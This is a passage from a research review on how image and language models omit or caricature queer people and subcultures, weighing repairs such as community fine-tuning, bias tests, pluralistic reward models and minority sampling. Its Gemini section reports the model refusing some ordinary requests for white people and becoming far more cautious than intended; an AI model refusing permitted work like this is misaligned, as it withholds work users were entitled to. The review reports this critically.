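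The tuned model drew clearer paths and more seats, but it did not consistently add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. One likely reason is that every training picture came from Stable Diffusion XL. If neither picture in a pair has tactile paving, voting on that pair can't teach the model to draw it. Preference data can make a look more common if the model already draws it occasionally, but teaching the model a look it never draws requires new pictures.

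The researchers also combined each person's judgements by majority. If someone preferred the left picture for comfort and safety but the right one for inclusivity, training counted only a preference for the left. This may have favoured pleasant streets over accessible ones. Neutral votes were most common for inclusivity and diversity, so those criteria offered less to learn from.

### Tuning language models on queer communities' text

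For language models, the longest line of work starts with *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which used a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ people about harmful stereotypes to build 45,540 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair make the same insulting claim, one about a queer group and the other about straight or cisgender people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the queer group, so 50 is balanced.

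The researchers fine-tuned 16 small models on either news articles or tweets about LGBTQ+ issues. They describe the tweets as written by the community, but they chose tweets by hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation, so outsiders probably wrote some of them.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) translated the test into German and added 387 pairs based on a survey of 103 queer people. One new pair compares "Masculine women drink beer" with the same claim about feminine women. They tuned eight models on 2,208 posts from queer-friendly Mastodon servers and recent articles from the newspaper *taz*.

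An average score can mislead, because models scoring 30 and 70 average a perfect 50. The table therefore also gives the models' average distance from 50, calculated from their published scores.

| Test and tuning text | Average score before / after | Average distance from 50 before / after |
|---|---|---|
| English, news | 66 / 57 | 16.5 / 9.2 |
| English, tweets | 66 / 50 | 16.5 / 7.5 |
| German translation, posts and articles | 49 / 48 | 5.0 / 9.5 |
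| German survey, posts and articles | 56 / 47 | 12.5 / 9.8 |

The English models became more balanced, though half of those tuned on tweets ended with scores below 50. Gains were much smaller for nonbinary and asexual people than for the LGBTQ+ community as a whole. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the tuning text by identity and balancing it.

In German, the same tuning made the models less balanced on the translated test and somewhat more balanced on the survey test. Morch and Braun had only 4.9 million words of tuning text, while each of the English collections had several million sentences. The models in both studies are also much smaller than current chatbots. The test measures only how readily a model repeats insults, so a perfect score would not show that the model can write a convincing drag queen character.

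### Testing the repaired model

The best test uses scenes absent from the training captions, such as a drag king at the dentist or repairing a bicycle. Members of the subculture should rate pictures from the original and repaired models without knowing which is which. A scorer like those in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* can screen large numbers of pictures for quality, but not for variety.

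The easiest way to detect copying is to generate several pictures from each training caption and find the training photograph closest to each picture. If the pictures resemble the training photographs much more than they resemble photographs of the performers kept out of training, the model has probably memorised people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the memorisation penalty reduced similarity to the training pictures and raised variety between outputs for new prompts by about a fifth, from 0.317 to 0.379.

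A fine-tuned model can give one person's features to the whole group even if no generated picture exactly copies a training photograph. Typical signs are the same jaw, tattoo or body shape in unrelated scenes. Adding more photographs of that person would make the problem worse, so the developer should remove some or add photographs of other people.

A repair can also replace an old stereotype with a new one. Liu and colleagues noticed that their tuned models tended to modernise pictures. They welcomed this because the original model often drew run-down buildings, but making every street in Nigeria look modern would also be inaccurate. A model tuned on glamorous queens might likewise stop producing comic and ugly ones. Comparing the mix of styles in the output with the mix in the community's collection would show whether this had happened.

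The developer can check for forgetting by running unrelated prompts through both models with the same starting noise. Liu and colleagues' best version produced pictures closer to the community collections, but its distance from a general set of everyday photographs rose by about 10% (from 4.40 to 4.82, where lower is better). This average loss is small, but the loss for a particular subject could be larger.

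Language models need the same check. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) tested whether tuned models could still work out which words refer to the same person, and found no significant loss. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a broader test. It tuned models for the five simulated personas they served worst, then retested all 63 to see whether results for the other 58 had changed. An image developer could likewise tune a model to depict drag kings better, then retest it on drag queens, butch women, men in suits and several unrelated groups.

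A LoRA add-on works only with a compatible base model. Of the models and add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic found on CivitAI, 94% depended on another model. When AstraliteHeart was planning the next Pony Diffusion, it was unclear whether Stable Diffusion 3, the intended base, would be available. A community should keep a copy of the base model if its licence allows, along with the photographs, captions and training settings. It could then train a new add-on if the contributors agree.

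### Default output and later preference tuning

Most of these repairs are meant to improve images whose prompts ask for the look. If every photograph of a goth has "goth" in its caption, the model can fit the new data by changing what it draws for that word, and its images for "a person at a bus stop" may change little. Liu and colleagues designed their method for prompts that name a culture. They also show more varied pictures for "a photo of a person", but these are selected examples, and they report no count.

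To change the default, the developer needs to include goths in training pictures with ordinary captions, such as "a person at a bus stop", at roughly the rate wanted in the model's output. If the target is one person in 200, 100 pictures of goths require about 19,900 pictures of other people. Training only on pictures of goths with such captions would push the rate far too high, and the model might show everyone at a bus stop as a goth.

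Larger changes to a model can alter its defaults. In one unwelcome example, popular CivitAI models produce naked women for the single word "woman". Jake Elwes's 2019 Zizi project used a face generator that took no prompts, so all its output was default output, and adding drag portraits to its training data visibly changed that output. But Elwes wanted distorted faces, so the project doesn't show that the same approach would produce faithful ones.

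None of the studies tested whether a restored look survives later preference tuning. The amplification formula suggests that this depends on what raters prefer. Suppose fine-tuning raises a look from 1% to 30% of the pictures for a prompt, and the developer then applies preference tuning with β = 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer the alternative, the look's odds shrink by a factor of (1.5)^10, or about 58, and its share falls to 0.7%. If 55% of raters prefer the restored look, its share rises to 76%.

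It is therefore safer to restore the look after general preference tuning, or to repeat the tests after every later training stage. A community can control the order of the stages only if it runs its own copy of the model.

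## Changing the preference objective, the sampler or the prompt

A developer who worries that preference tuning will undo a repair can change the tuning objective. Someone who only runs a finished model can change how it samples, and a user who can only write prompts can reword them. These repairs need few or no new photographs from the community, which helps when a group is small or doesn't want to provide them. But they mostly change how often a look appears, so they can't add one the model never learned to draw.

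### Rewarding variety during preference tuning

Standard preference tuning uses a single weight, β, to penalise a model for moving away from the reference model. Slocum and colleagues point out that this penalty combines two quantities. Entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its outputs, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely those outputs are under the reference model. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives each quantity its own weight:

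average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

With α = β, this is the standard objective. As before, let p be the share of votes for look A, a the reference model's share of A, and q the tuned model's share. The best solution is then

q/(1 − q) = [a/(1 − a)]^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

The table applies this to an 80:20 vote for A over B, with β = 0.1.

| α | Share of B if the reference model draws it 50% of the time | Share of B if the reference model draws it 1% of the time |
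|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard tuning) | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 13.6% |

At α = 1, a model that started with equal shares reproduces the raters' split. The last column shows why two weights are useful. Raising β to 1 in the standard objective would also stop it from amplifying the vote, but it would keep the reference model's full 99:1 preference for A, leaving B with only 0.25%.

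But a high α also makes other rare outputs more common, including botched ones, unless the reward model scores them low enough.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared it with ordinary DPO at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature flattens each token's probability distribution separately, which adds variety but soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature for all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. It beat every sampling method they tried in six of the nine.

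In one example, the DPO model kept giving the doctor in a short story the same name. When α was twice β, the names and family relationships varied more, and the text had far fewer garbled words than text sampled at a high temperature. But if β is 0.1, then α is 0.2, and the formula gives a 20% minority only one output in 1,000. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between the standard setting and α = 1, because quality fell at high values of α.

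The drawback is clearer in their mathematics tests. With α only 10% larger than β, the model solved 24% of easy school problems on the first attempt, compared with 34% for ordinary DPO. On hard problems with 128 attempts, it solved 58%, compared with 49% for DPO. Variety therefore helped when the model could try many times, and it might also help someone who generates a page of pictures and picks one.

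All these experiments used text. They are good evidence that the method can make a small language model's answers more varied, but they can't show that it would bring back a particular style of drag. An image version would also need a way to estimate entropy, which is difficult for diffusion models.

### Reward models that keep groups apart

Soft Preference Learning still pools everyone's votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two alternatives. One uses information about the raters to learn a separate reward for each group or person. The other gives each output a range of rewards instead of a single number, distinguishing a picture that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre.

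With separate rewards, a developer can maximise the score of the worst-off group instead of the average score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that this max-min rule can protect minority views. Suppose 95% of raters give a man in a suit 1 and a man in a dress 0, and the other 5% do the reverse. Maximising the average produces only suits. The max-min rule produces equal numbers of each, because any other mix would leave one group with a score below 0.5.

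The rule ignores the size of each group, so it may give a tiny minority more of the output than even its members want. It also protects any group with a distinct taste, including people who never want to see a man in a dress. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* says that these methods typically need stable, coherent groups. Very small groups may have too little data, and large ones can hide differences among their members.

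Another approach shares data between raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few basic reward functions, V₁ to V_K, and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them:

rater's reward = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Once the model has learned the basic functions, it needs only a few weights to describe a new rater. But if every basic function scores the suit above the dress, every possible mixture does too. A man who prefers the dress then couldn't get a reward function that scores the dress higher, however many votes he cast, unless the developer retrained the basic functions.

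Predictions for people outside the training data are also weak. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested a model of individual taste on pairs of pictures that users disagreed about. It predicted the preferred picture 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. A reward model that scores each picture the same for every user can reach only 50% on evenly split pairs, so the model is an improvement, but a small one for new users.

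A group too small to appear among the raters therefore gains little or nothing from these methods. If one rater in 200 is a goth and, independently, one pair of pictures in 200 shows goth dress, five million votes would include about 125 in which a goth judged goth dress, while 7,500 votes would probably include none. It is more efficient to recruit members of the group, as was done for the Community Scorers, and use their ratings to filter pictures or tune the generator.

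### Local preference neighbourhoods

Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, describe a method for recovering "local preference neighborhoods". The phrase suggests groups of people with similar tastes, but these neighbourhoods consist of altered copies of a picture that somebody preferred. The method, PrefLens, works in four steps:

1. Take the winning picture from a human vote and make 100 altered copies, each with 3 to 11 random changes such as noise, colour shifts, warping, blur or missing regions.
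2. Score the copies with ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, and discard those whose scores are too close to the original's.
3. Group the remaining copies by their scores and choose a varied selection from each group.
4. Train the generator to prefer the original to each selected copy.

Bansal and colleagues applied this to 7,459 human votes. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, then compared each tuned model with its original on 500 prompts. The tuned models won 69% and 74% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores. Models tuned on the human votes alone won 50% and 47%. PrefLens used two of the five scores to select the copies, but it did well on the other three too. When three annotators chose among pictures from three models, they ranked those from PrefLens first in 49–78% of cases, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

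This is good evidence that the method improves general appeal with few votes. It doesn't separate one group's taste from another's, and Bansal and colleagues leave disagreement between raters to future work. It may harm the depiction of unusual clothes less than ordinary votes do, because the winning and losing images usually show the same person in the same outfit, so the outfit can't explain why one won. But the method always treats noise, blur and distortion as faults. It might make a generator worse at producing the rough look of a photocopied punk flyer, or the "mushy" pictures that some queer artists wanted from DALL-E.

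### Weaker or time-limited guidance

People who run an open model can lower the guidance strength without retraining the model. This should reduce caricature, but prompts for a man in a dress may more often produce a man in a suit.

Guidance strength can't always be lowered further. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a strength of 7.5 but SDXL-Lightning, a four-step distilled model, at 1, which means no extra guidance. If a model like this has lost a look, the user may have to go back to the slower model it was distilled from.

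A compromise is to use strong guidance only during part of the sampling:

guidance strength = w between two chosen steps, and 1 at all other steps

Um and Ye cite Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who found that limiting guidance to an interval of the sampling process improved picture quality and brought the pictures closer to the real distribution. They also note that strong guidance is especially likely to make pictures less realistic when applied early in sampling. Turning guidance off during those early steps might vary the pose and layout more than the clothes, because the generator seems to settle clothing later. An auditor should therefore try several intervals and count the looks that appear instead of relying on a variety score.

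Condition-annealed sampling (CADS) adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, then gradually removes the noise. In Um and Ye's test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this made pictures for the same prompt more varied, reducing their average similarity from 0.62 to 0.55. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match the prompt, fell slightly, from 31.4 to 31.3. But CADS is designed to reproduce the variety in the training data, so a look that is rare there should stay rare.

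### Steering towards unusual pictures

Minority sampling favours pictures that a model would otherwise rarely produce. Raising the temperature, as users of language models do, works poorly for this in a diffusion model. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) explains that flattening the distribution at every noise level gives a different result from flattening the distribution of finished pictures, and that errors in the model's predictions can also spoil the image. It proposes another method, which needs no guidance.

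Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, developed an early method called minority guidance. It relies on a bias in how diffusion models remove noise. When a model has to guess a clean picture from a very noisy one in a single step, its best guess is an average of the pictures that fit, so common features tend to replace unusual ones. The method has four steps:

1. Add heavy noise to each training picture and have the model reconstruct it in one step.
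2. Calculate the minority score, which is the average difference between the original and the reconstruction.
3. Sort the pictures into levels by score, and train a classifier to recognise these levels in noisy pictures.
4. During sampling, use the classifier to push each unfinished picture towards a high level.

Um and colleagues measured the distance between generated pictures and the most unusual real photographs in a collection of celebrity faces, where lower is better. The distance fell from 75 with ordinary sampling to 27 with minority guidance, compared with 52 when using labels for known minority features, such as glasses. The proportion of realistic pictures also fell, from 0.97 to 0.89 on a standard precision measure.

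The classifier can require a lot of computing time. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, put it at 40 days on a V100 graphics processor for one large dataset. Their own version needs no classifier. It reconstructs the unfinished picture, adds noise, reconstructs it again, and adjusts the picture to make the two reconstructions differ more.

For text prompts, Um and Ye's later method, MinorityPrompt, adds an invented word to the end of the prompt. During sampling, it repeatedly adjusts the numbers representing this word to make the picture less likely under the original prompt. It leaves the user's words unchanged, which helps preserve what the user asked for.

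### When "rare" means a strange background

These methods don't require the rarity to be in the person. In *Don't Play Favorites*, the rare faces had hats or glasses, and the rare bedrooms had extra objects. A sampler that favors rare images could meet its objective for the prompt "person at a bus stop" by putting an intricate mosaic behind an ordinary commuter.

Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, criticise earlier methods for this reason, noting that a dog on a white background may be rare for one generator but not in the world. Their method instead measures rarity with DINOv2, an image-recognition model trained on 142 million pictures. The method calculates how much tiny changes to a picture would alter DINOv2's representation of it, which earlier research had linked to how common that kind of picture is. After about a fifth of the sampling, when the prompt has already shaped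 the picture, the sampler starts steering towards less common kinds.

The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A lower typicality score means a more unusual picture.

| Sampler | Match with prompt (CLIPScore) | General appeal (PickScore) | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.52 | 21.49 | −292 |
| CADS | 31.46 | 21.28 | −311 |
| MinorityPrompt | 31.56 | 21.32 | −322 |
| Park and Um's method | 31.46 | 21.50 | −355 |

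Park and Um's method directly optimises the measure in the last column, so its lead there is unsurprising. The more informative result is that prompt match and general appeal hardly changed. Their examples include elderly women in military uniform and men with long hair, which ordinary sampling had not shown for the same prompts and starting noise. Um and Ye likewise show MinorityPrompt changing people's age and skin colour. These are selected examples, however, and neither study reports how often such changes occurred.

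A direct test would generate several hundred pictures of "a person at a bus stop" with and without minority sampling, crop them to the person, and have people record clothes, hair and make-up. It should also include prompts such as "a man in a dress". Minority sampling steers away from the model's usual result, so it might bring back the dress if the model usually draws a suit instead, but remove it if the model usually draws the dress.

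Both research groups warn that someone could reverse their methods to make pictures more conventional. The methods also slow sampling by adding calculations, and ordinary users of a closed service can't apply them.

### Detailed prompts and automatic rewriting

Anyone can write a more detailed prompt. "A goth man in his fifties with a shaved head, a plain black coat and silver rings" leaves less room for caricature than "a goth". Word choice can also make a large difference, as Vonderhaar and colleagues found when they compared "gay" and "same-sex" in their test of couples. A detailed prompt may still fail, since Qwen-Image often didn't follow explicit requests in Dai and colleagues' hard cases.

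Vague requests for originality may do very little. Um and Ye used "commonly-looking" as a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered their measure of how likely the pictures were only from 1.037 to 1.034, while MinorityPrompt lowered it to 0.897.

Users can also keep generating pictures from the same prompt. If a prompt works one time in five, 14 pictures give a 96% chance of at least one success. But this puts the work on the people the model represents badly, and it doesn't change what everyone else sees by default.

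A vendor can change the default by rewriting prompts automatically. Suppose a generator never shows a goth unless asked, and succeeds 80% of the time when the prompt contains the word. Adding "goth" to one open-ended request in 160 would put a goth in one picture in 200. But if the model draws every goth as a caricature, this would only spread the caricature. The vendor could instead insert varied descriptions written by members of the subculture, like those in the Community Libraries. Ungless and colleagues' survey suggests that just adding a flag or pin would be unpopular.

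### Gemini and the US order on "woke AI"

The best-known failure of added diversity involved Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers also produced people of the wrong race, and Gemini refused some requests for white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people that month and began restoring the feature later that year. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended.

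Google's explanation doesn't establish how much of the problem came from prompt rewriting or from training. Either way, the system varied traits that the historical setting had already determined. A rewriting rule for subcultures would also need to avoid changing such traits. A goth at a bus stop in 1943 would be an anachronism. But removing all nonconforming dress from historical scenes would also be a mistake, because a man could plausibly have worn a dress on a wartime stage.

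The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), signed on 23 July, gives vendors that sell to the US government another reason for caution. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a "pervasive and destructive" ideology that can distort AI output. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order also names "transgenderism" and critical race theory among its targets.

*Executive Order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output (*Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025).

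Trump's executive order on "woke" AI governs federal purchasing and doesn't ban pictures or stories about trans people. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. A vendor might still apply one cautious policy to all its customers. This seems more likely to affect automatic prompt rewriting than responses to explicit requests, because the vendor chooses what the rewriting adds.

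Measuring the order's effect would require running the same prompts on the same services before and after July 2025. Balestri's counts can't provide this comparison because both image models he tested came out after the order. Even a clear change between dates could have other causes, such as new training data or a different safety filter. Saved prompts and outputs from before the order would help, especially if they included stories about trans characters as well as pictures.

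### Comparing the repairs

The table rates only the evidence for minority looks, so a method with strong evidence for general variety or appeal can still rate poorly.

| Repair | Failure it may address | Main cost | Evidence for minority looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Omission and caricature | New tuning; lower quality if α is high | Indirect: more variety in text, no tests on images |
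| Separate rewards for groups or individuals | Omission and reversion | Enough votes from members | Weak for groups missing from the raters |
| PrefLens | None directly | New tuning; may penalise deliberately rough styles | None: the gains are in general appeal |
| Weaker or time-limited guidance | Caricature | Looser match with the prompt; possibly more reversion | Moderate in theory, but no counts of subcultural dress |
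| Minority sampling | Omission | Slower sampling; irrelevant oddities | Weak: selected examples of age, skin colour and hair |
| Detailed prompts | Reversion and caricature | Users' time; no change to the default | Moderate: wording has large effects, but explicit requests often fail |
| Automatic rewriting | Omission | Historical errors; may spread caricature | Weak: Gemini shows the risk, and the benefit for subcultures is untested |
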